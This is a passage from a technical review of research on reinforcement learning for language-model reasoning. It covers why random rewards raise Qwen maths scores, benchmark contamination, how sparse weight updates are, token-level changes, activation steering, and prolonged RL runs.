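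By contrast, the Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters almost never improved under random or wrong rewards, and sometimes got worse. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed little under those rewards and improved substantially only when the reward was correct.

### Why an empty reward can raise a score

Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. RL with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the observed gain.

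Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by making the model start every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost points because it wrote code in 92% of its solutions but was more accurate in prose. When RL improved that model, nearly all the gain came from problems where it switched from code to prose.

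Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong labels are close to the true answer, so rewarding answers that match them still reinforces mostly sound reasoning.

The effect of random rewards is harder to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push correct responses down as much as up on average, even when most responses are correct. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token that starts at 2% reaches it at 2.4%, while one that starts at 80% can rise to 96%. A token above 83.3% can never reach the limit, since no probability exceeds 100%.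 The rule therefore gives likely tokens more room to rise, and in this model those tokens often begin a piece of Python.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, and within 650 steps none of those runs showed the steady improvement seen with clipping. With other random seeds, some unclipped runs improved and others got worse. In the first version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

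Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that it makes the model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone does not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, in experiments with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and cite work by Oertell and colleagues that found no consistent gain. Both the cause of these gains and how widely they occur are still disputed.

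### Did the model remember the test?

Part of the problem may be that some models have already seen the benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any of the endings.

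There is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorisation also explained the effect of random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic expressions generated by a program. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding incorrect answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers conclude that spurious rewards work by helping the model recall memorised answers.

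That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. The new problems were unfamiliar, but they were also a different kind of task, and a habit that helps with geometry or algebra may not help with a long string of fractions. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. But when they changed the story around a problem, the model stopped writing code, so it may have memorised which method goes with which wording.

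The AIME competition allows a closer comparison, because the 2024 and 2025 problems are similar in kind but the 2025 ones appeared after the models' training data ended. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. The numbers are noisy because there are so few problems, but they fit the contamination explanation.

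*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this kind of recall inside the network. Its method counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before RL and right afterwards. This assumes that those questions were leaked, which is part of what has to be proved for the contamination account to hold.

The starting score was also misleadingly low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard layout for user messages, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen's base models. They argue that much of RL's apparent gain only restored the score the model had without the template. A project page by Shao's group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. That is nearly as much as the gain from 300 steps of RL with random rewards.

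### Random rewards on broad and narrow prompts

Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment showed how much a behaviour's starting probability matters. They also tested whether the choice of prompts changes the effect of random rewards, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 prompts from everyday chatbot conversations. Training on the maths problems raised the model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks, while training on the conversations barely raised it on one and lowered it on the other.

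A repeat of the experiment used a version of OLMo 3 that had already had SFT. With 10,000 prompts on maths, code and following instructions, the model's scores collapsed after about 400 steps in every area measured. With 100 maths prompts, the damage stayed mostly within maths. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while scores fell from about 65% to 62% on a general-knowledge test and from about 79% to 77% on an instruction-following test.

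Clay and colleagues explain both results by saying that narrow training makes a model more certain of the responses it was already likely to give, which helps if those responses are mostly right and hurts if they are mostly wrong. This explanation fits the Qwen result but not the OLMo 3 result as well, because a model that already answers 86% of GSM8K questions correctly should benefit from becoming more certain. They also suggest that likely responses gain because they are sampled, and so rewarded, more often. This can't be the complete explanation, because GRPO subtracts the average reward, so likely responses are also penalised more often.

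The broad sets also contained 100 times as many prompts as the narrow ones, so the narrow runs repeated each prompt far more often. Clay and colleagues consider this repetition part of the mechanism, but the design can't separate its effect from that of subject matter. A run on 10,000 maths problems, or on 100 mixed ones, would separate the two. Shao and colleagues got their gains with a much larger set of maths problems, so heavy repetition is probably unnecessary for Qwen.

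### RL on a single example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a method that trains a model repeatedly on one problem with a correct answer. When Shao and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points, only 3.1 fewer than with the full training set.

Nearly all of the gain from one-example RL must come from abilities the model already had, because one answer to one problem can't contain the methods needed for hundreds of others. A correct label may not be essential either, since random rewards on many problems raised the score by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues also tried one-example RL on ten models from several families. It worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the others.

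*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on a single well-chosen maths problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. The choice of problem therefore affects what RL brings out. Training on the same problem with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

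### Checking and backtracking before RL

Model families can gain different amounts from RL for reasons other than memorised tests. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both base models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

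The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking after a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before RL. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, rarely backtracked.

They then used SFT on example solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to add the habits to Llama. After the same RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama did equally well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, so it had not needed correct solutions to copy. It stayed at 30–35% when the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, so longer responses alone were not enough.

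In models that started with all four habits, RL made backtracking and checking more common but made setting subgoals and working backwards rarer. The examples had made all four available, and RL then reinforced the ones that worked best in this game.

Countdown rewards trial and error, and the SFT examples were all Countdown problems, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical documents rich in the four habits, and trained a control model on the same amount of text with few of them. After RL on Countdown, the first model performed about as well as Qwen-2.5-3B, while the control improved little. Qwen's writing style can't explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets of documents into the same format. The experiment covers one game and 3-billion-parameter models, but the researchers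 changed the habits directly, so it is better evidence that the habits cause the improvement than a comparison between Qwen and Llama.

### What a gain in score can prove

A rise in a Qwen model's maths score is weak evidence that the reward taught it anything, because random rewards also raise the score. In the main experiment, random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A researcher who tried a new reward on that model alone could report a gain of 20 points even if the reward taught the model nothing. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing on several model families and including a random or wrong reward as a control. The template results show that researchers also need to measure the starting model with the prompt that suits it best.

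Correct rewards may still teach the model something. Random and correct rewards seem to have produced similar scores in different ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing more code under random rewards, whereas under correct rewards its use of code rose at first and then fell as its prose solutions became more accurate. The 7.7-point gap between the two gains doesn't capture this difference, so it isn't a reliable measure of what the correct reward contributed.

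Correct rewards also worked on OLMo2-7B and on newly generated arithmetic, where the controls failed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the base model's limit on the arithmetic. In their MATH-500 tests, they estimated the base model's limit from 16 attempts per problem, far fewer than the 1,024 other researchers have used to measure coverage. The arithmetic result is good evidence that the model learned from the reward, but weaker evidence that it learned to solve problems it could never have solved before.

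## What does RL change inside the model?

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that most analyses of RL grade outputs and do not look at what changes inside the network. A score alone reveals little about what a model has learned. Other researchers have compared models before and after RL by their weights, the probabilities they give to individual tokens, and the internal computations behind steps such as checking an answer. In all three comparisons, RL usually changes less than SFT does. That doesn't prove that RL adds little ability, because a small internal change can have a large effect.

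### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after RL, treating two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. By this measure, RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. The other models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some were trained with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses and which the paper counts as RL.

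The RL updates changed few weights, but those weights were spread across nearly every layer and matrix, and the updates had almost full rank. This differs from a low-rank adapter, which changes many weights according to a simple pattern.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed in the full run. With an RL method called PRIME, this restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the full run, and 90.5% of the weights in the two trained models matched. Developers can't use this as a shortcut, because finding out which weights to train requires the full run. Which weights changed was partly repeatable, though. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

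The KL penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed. A GRPO run left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training text mattered far more. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Most weights therefore seem to stay unchanged mainly because the model is trained on text to which it already assigns high probability, and a developer can do that without RL.

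### What counts as an unchanged weight

These counts depend on how the weights are stored. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before it rounds to the next bfloat16 value. If later steps cancel earlier ones, the stored value may never change.

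Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, which accumulates these small changes. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both copies while training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The share of weights that changed in an average GRPO step depended almost entirely on the number format.

| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
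| FP16, a finer 16-bit format | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The same update can count as changing nearly every weight or nearly none. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next in every model they tested, the largest of which had 671 billion parameters.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found the same pattern in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters over 400 steps. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but only about 1% of the bfloat16 values changed. They attribute this to RL's small learning rates. Their runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, and SFT typically uses larger rates. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the difference between RL and SFT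 in Mukherjee and colleagues' counts.

If the trainer keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights, small updates are lost for good. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, notes that losing them acts like a lower learning rate.

Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance of 0.00001 can also miss changes to small weights, because neighbouring bfloat16 values below about 0.002 in magnitude are closer together than that. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison but counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical.

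| Trained model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on maths | 53.8% |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | RL on mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | RL on maths | 68.3% |
| UloRL, 30 billion | RL on maths | 91.7% |

RL still leaves many more weights unchanged than SFT does, but Mukherjee and colleagues' headline figure of 5–30% of parameters changed is too low for several of these models. The two 14-billion-parameter models make the fairest comparison because they share a base model and perform about equally well at maths. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate in an RL run, most of the sparsity in the weight changes disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in 32 bits had the same effect without improving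 performance.

### Why the changes fall where they do

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates": a KL anchor, the geometry of the pretrained weights and numerical precision.

The KL anchor limits how far the model's output distribution can move in one step. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new models is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in each direction. If the step's KL divergence is at most $K$, and the sensitivity is at least $\mu$ in the directions of the update, then

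$$\|\delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

This holds even without an explicit penalty, because clipping also limits each step. That may be why removing the penalty had so little effect on Mukherjee and colleagues' counts. But the limit applies to each step separately, so thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change. The limit is also weak in directions where $\mu$ is close to zero, because the weights can move far in those directions with little effect on the outputs.

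The second gate, geometry, concerns the direction of the update. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each turning one input pattern into one output pattern with a certain strength. The strongest are its principal components. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the outputs especially sensitive to changes in these components, so small RL steps mostly change the weights in other directions. In Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, RL hardly rotated the directions of the principal components and barely changed their strengths. SFT changed both much more.

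RL's visible changes also avoided the individual weights that contribute most to the principal components. Precision, the third gate, could partly explain this, because a large weight needs a bigger update before its bfloat16 value changes, and many of these weights are probably large. The rotation measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on counting changed values.

To test whether the geometry of the pretrained weights determines where RL changes them, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues altered the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function those layers compute. They then ran RL on the altered and original models and compared which positions changed. In the altered layers, the two runs changed the same positions no more often than expected by chance, while in the other layers the overlap stayed high. This shows that where RL changes the weights depends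 on their pretrained values. But altering a layer this way moves all of its directions to new positions, so the overlap would probably have dropped whether or not RL avoids the principal directions.

An experiment that froze some of the weights tests that second point more directly. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RL that updated only small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the course of RL on all the weights and reached comparable accuracy. RL that updated only the principal half moved away from the starting model more slowly and performed worse.

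### A few decisive tokens

Weights affect a user only through the text the model writes, so Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, examined how RL changes the choice of each token. They took solutions written by an RL-trained model and, at every position, compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model given the same preceding text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and at most $\log 2$ (about 0.69).

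Two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B were compared with the base model. One came from SimpleRL, which uses GRPO, and the other from DAPO, which is less constrained. On solutions to AIME 2024 problems, the SimpleRL version's probabilities were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and the DAPO version's were at more than 83%. SFT on the same base model changed the probabilities at many more positions.

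Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few changed positions caused the higher scores. In the first test, the base model wrote the solution, but the RL model chose the next token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The second test reversed the roles. The counts below are averages per solution and exclude swaps that produced the same token.

| Test and RL version | RL tokens added to base text | Accuracy | Base tokens added to RL text | Accuracy |
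|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to recover or remove the whole gain from SimpleRL, while DAPO's larger gain took a few hundred. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so no single token was decisive. On AIME 2025, swapping in the base model's tokens lowered the RL models' scores slightly below the base model's own, so some of the drop may come from mixing two models in one solution.

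At positions where the RL and base models disagreed strongly, the RL model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. In about 30% of cases, both models ranked the same token first and only the probabilities differed. For DAPO, about 5% of the RL model's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, while for SimpleRL almost none did. Meng and colleagues conclude that RL mostly selects among plausible tokens, but they add that the rare promotion of unlikely tokens may still matter for reasoning.

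The swaps do not show that the base model could have made the same choices on its own, because the RL model determined both where to make a swap and which token to use. Similarly, a chess master could rescue a beginner's game by choosing a few moves that the beginner had already considered, but the beginner would still not know which ones to play.

### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the ability to carry out a reasoning step from the knowledge of when to use it. Their method works on activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text.

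1. They collected solutions from a reasoning model and averaged its activations over each sentence. A small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each list with a few features, sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each category, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations. Its purpose was to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next token at positions where the two disagreed.
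3. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Whenever the models disagree on the next token, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model. A small extra network sets the strength.

If the hybrid scores as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already be able to carry out most of the necessary steps when something triggers them. The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain.

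| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base, hybrid, reasoning model | MATH500: base, hybrid, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 51.9, 68.1, 74.7 | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 71.5, 90.7, 93.4 | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2 | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6 | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 |
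| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7, 77.9, 97.9 | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 |

Across four RL-trained models and three maths tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap while steering roughly 5–12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% recovery for SFT, but that average includes QwQ-32B, and the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. The distilled hybrids recovered less despite steering more of the tokens (12–24%).

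The three 32-billion-parameter models provide the cleanest comparison because they all started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. On GSM8K, the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap for the RL-trained model and 32% for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new steps or alters existing ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture distillation's changes poorly.

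The hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average, but they did less well for the larger RL-trained models on harder problems. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, they recovered only about half of the gap on MATH500 and on another set of competition problems. The unrecovered half could include new mechanisms, or it could reflect the limits of steering with so few vectors.

Control experiments on two of the RL-trained models show that the vectors and the choice of category both matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing categories at random cut this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids perform worse than the base models.

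The hybrid still depends heavily on the RL-trained model, which processes every token and determines when to intervene. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors can't contain enough information to specify correct answers. But a choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only 10 bits, so three steered tokens could in principle be enough. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the hybrid passes on answers this way, though the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out.

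### Which attention heads stay in use

If RL mostly reuses existing steps, it should also disturb the model's existing circuits less than SFT does. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with RL.

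To find a circuit, the researchers paired chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the order of the answer options. They replaced the activity of some attention heads on one question with the activity of the same heads on the other, and searched for a small set of heads whose replacement would switch the answer. In the original model, this set contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. The RL-trained model's circuit included about 68% of those heads, and the SFT model's included 52%. The RL-trained model also retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model did.

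Some of this overlap would occur by chance. The circuits after RL and SFT contained about 51% and 46% of all heads, so random sets of the same sizes would include about 51% and 46% of the original circuit. RL's overlap is 17 points above chance, and SFT's is 6 points above. Repeating the search on one unchanged model would show how much of the remaining difference between RL and SFT is noise.

The order of training also complicates the claim that RL preserves circuits. Since RL began from the SFT model, any heads that SFT removed from the circuit must have come back during RL. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued RL may restore such components. They also identified the circuits using chemistry questions, not the older abilities that the models might forget, so the experiment doesn't directly connect the lost heads to the lost abilities. It covers one small model, two passes through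 the data and only attention heads.

The RL-trained model kept more of the original circuit than the SFT model did, but its output probabilities moved further from the original model's. This suggests that smaller internal changes don't always mean smaller changes in behaviour.

### What a small change can do

Suppose a network has one part that adds and another that multiplies, and it uses the first when an internal score is below zero and the second when the score is above zero. On the pencil question the score is −0.01, so the network adds 17 and 24 and answers 41. If training raises the score by 0.02, the network multiplies and answers 408. The change is tiny, but every problem with a score near zero may now get a different answer. Very small changes can matter in real models too, as with the update of only 13 parameters that raised a Qwen model's maths scores.

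Conversely, a large change in the weights may have no effect on behaviour. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rewrote two layers of a model, changing a great many weights without changing what the model computed. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much ability RL has added.

The token results can understate RL's effect, because modest changes at single steps multiply over a whole solution. If the base model would pick each of SimpleRL's 38 tokens 20% of the time, it would pick all 38 about once in $4 \times 10^{26}$ attempts. RL can therefore produce, as a common result, a line of reasoning that the base model would almost never have written, without raising the probability of any unlikely token. The base model may still be able to solve the problem, since many other sequences also lead to the right answer.

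Venhoff and colleagues' distinction between "how" and "when" also allows for new abilities. Long multiplication consists of multiplying single digits, carrying and adding. A model that can do all of these but uses them in the wrong order can't multiply long numbers. If RL teaches it the right order, it gains a skill even though it could already do each step. The rule for ordering the steps may itself be a new mechanism.

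The length of training also limits what these experiments can show. Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run lasted fewer than 400 steps. Meng and colleagues tracked token changes in a 7-billion-parameter model only up to checkpoint 200, when its differences from the base model were still growing. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights levelled off near 80%, which Mukherjee and colleagues took to mean that further training would matter less. But under the stricter count, only 38% of weights were unchanged in the first ProRL model and 36% in its successor, after training that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say lasted more than 3,000 steps.

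## What changes when RL runs longer?

Many of the experiments that support the reweighting view stopped after a few hundred steps. Some researchers reply that these runs ended too early to show new abilities, which take thousands of steps to develop. Longer runs keep raising scores for a while, sometimes on tasks that the starting model almost never solved. But the gains shrink as training continues, and a new ability can be hard to tell apart from many small improvements in old ones.

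### Four measures of length

The length of an RL run can be measured in steps, rollouts, computation or distance from the starting model, and a run that is short by one measure is often not short by another. Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, but each step used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, for a total of about 1.6 million rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 52 times as many steps but on only about three times as many rollouts.

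*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presents a training recipe called ScaleRL and reports the longest open run described here. It also gives figures for ProRL, an earlier attempt at prolonged training.

| Run | Parameters | Steps | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, longest GRPO run | 7 billion | 450 | 58,000 prompts, several rollouts each |
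| Cheng and colleagues | 12 and 14 billion | 200 | 1.6 million |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | about 2,000 | 0.13 or 2 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 8 billion | 7,400 | about 15 million |

ProRL has two possible totals because its batch size of 64 could mean 64 rollouts or 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The ScaleRL total assumes that its batch of 2,048 counts rollouts, as the recipe's standard batch of 768 does. The number of parameter updates per step also varies, since some researchers update once per batch and others split the batch and update several times.

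Ranking the runs by computation gives yet another order. Khatri and colleagues put both DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL and their own longest run at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). But they trained a far smaller model on newer chips, so the same GPU-hours produced nearly three times as many rollouts.

The theory of reweighting is mainly about how far a model moves from its starting point, which none of these counts measures. For instance, Cheng and colleagues used twice ScaleRL's learning rate, so each of their steps could move the weights further. To know how far a model has moved, researchers need to measure its KL divergence from the starting model or the change in its weights.

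### ProRL

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its successor, ProRL v2, reached 3,000 steps of training on maths, code, science, instruction following, and puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection.

Long runs often become unstable or settle on too few kinds of output. The ProRL v2 recipe discards prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and its clipping rule gives token probabilities more room to rise than to fall. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the model being trained.

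These resets loosen the limit that the penalty puts on reweighting. With a fixed reference model, the odds of a right answer can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β). They can grow by that factor again after each reset, so the limit over $m$ periods is exp(m/β). At β = 0.2, a solution that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts could rise to about once in 6.7 million in the first period, once in 45,000 in the second, once in 300 in the third and one in three in the fourth. These are upper limits, and the model would still have to sample the solution to reach them.

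The ProRL paper reports many tasks on which the starting model never produced a correct solution, no matter how many times the researchers sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. The paper concludes that RL can discover ways of solving problems that are entirely absent from the starting model. But a finite number of failed samples cannot show that the starting model's success rate was exactly zero.

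In tests by Wu and colleagues, prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some puzzles. Across all the benchmarks, however, ProRL v2 lost the ability to solve more questions than it newly learned to solve.

### Twenty steps in a row

A sceptic can explain a jump from zero to nearly 100% without any new pathway. Recall the task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. The starting model can already perform every step, but it gets each one right only 10% of the time. As RL makes the steps more reliable, success at the whole task rises like this:

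| Reliability of each step | Success at the whole task | At least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | once in $10^{20}$ | practically never |
| 60% | once in 27,000 | 4% |
| 70% | once in 1,250 | 56% |
| 80% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | practically always |

As the reliability of each step rises from 60% to 80%, the model goes from almost never solving the task in 1,024 attempts to almost always solving it at least once. A researcher who measured only this coverage would see the ability appear suddenly, while one who graded each step would see steady improvement.

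A pass-or-fail reward on the whole task couldn't start this process, because no rollout would succeed. Training would need shorter tasks that use the same steps. A two-step version succeeds 1% of the time at first, which is enough for RL to learn from. If that training raised the reliability of each step to 50%, a four-step version would succeed about 6% of the time, and training could move on to it. A long run on tasks of mixed difficulty might provide this progression, unlike a short run on uniformly hard tasks.

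Defenders of RL can accept all of this and still argue that, in practice, ability means reliability. At a million attempts per second, $10^{20}$ attempts would take about three million years. A pianist who gets each bar right one time in ten can't play the piece. If she learned to play it through practice, nobody would say that practicing had merely reweighted her existing performances. The change would also count as capability creation under Li and Liu's definition, which includes only what a model can produce on a finite budget.

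The reply seems right about the word "ability", but the sceptic's explanation still matters for predicting what RL can do next. If RL only makes existing steps more reliable, it should fail on a task that includes one step the model never takes, however reliable the other 19 become. Researchers could check a claimed new ability by giving the starting model the correct work before each step and measuring how often it gets that step right. Compounding is a plausible explanation of the gain if all of these rates are well above zero, but not if one of them is practically zero before RL and high afterwards.

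### When more steps stop helping

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL*, which shares several authors with ProRL, that the ProRL model's maths performance levelled off at about 3,000 steps and then got worse. It improved again when they raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512.

Their explanation concerns the answers that a batch of rollouts happens to miss. They model a single choice among many tokens, some correct and some not. If $Q$ is the total probability of the correct tokens, one update with $N$ samples changes it by

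$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S)(1-Q)A + (S-R_w)\,Q\,B + S\big(Q\,U_w-(1-Q)\,U_c\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens. $S$ is the sum of the sampled tokens' probabilities, each multiplied by the token's reward. $A$ and $B$ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and wrong sampled tokens, and $U_c$ and $U_w$ are the same sums for tokens that no rollout sampled. Only the last term can reduce $Q$, for instance when the batch earns a positive reward but contains no sample of a common correct token.

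More rollouts shrink that last term, because a token with probability $p$ goes unsampled in $N$ rollouts with probability $(1-p)^N$. A correct option that the model takes 1% of the time is missing from 85% of batches of 16 but from only 0.6% of batches of 512. Training also discards fewer prompts with larger groups, which nearly doubled generation speed on the researchers' hardware.

Liu and colleagues go further and say that with enough rollouts, RL can reliably learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their evidence is a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are correct. When they drew very large samples, every correct token became more likely. But the correct tokens all started with essentially the same score, so the simulation doesn't cover a rare right answer competing with a common one. The formula guarantees only that the total probability of correct answers grows. Even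 with the exact gradient, which is equivalent to unlimited rollouts, a rare right answer can become less likely, as in the earlier example where it fell from 0.1% to 0.08%.

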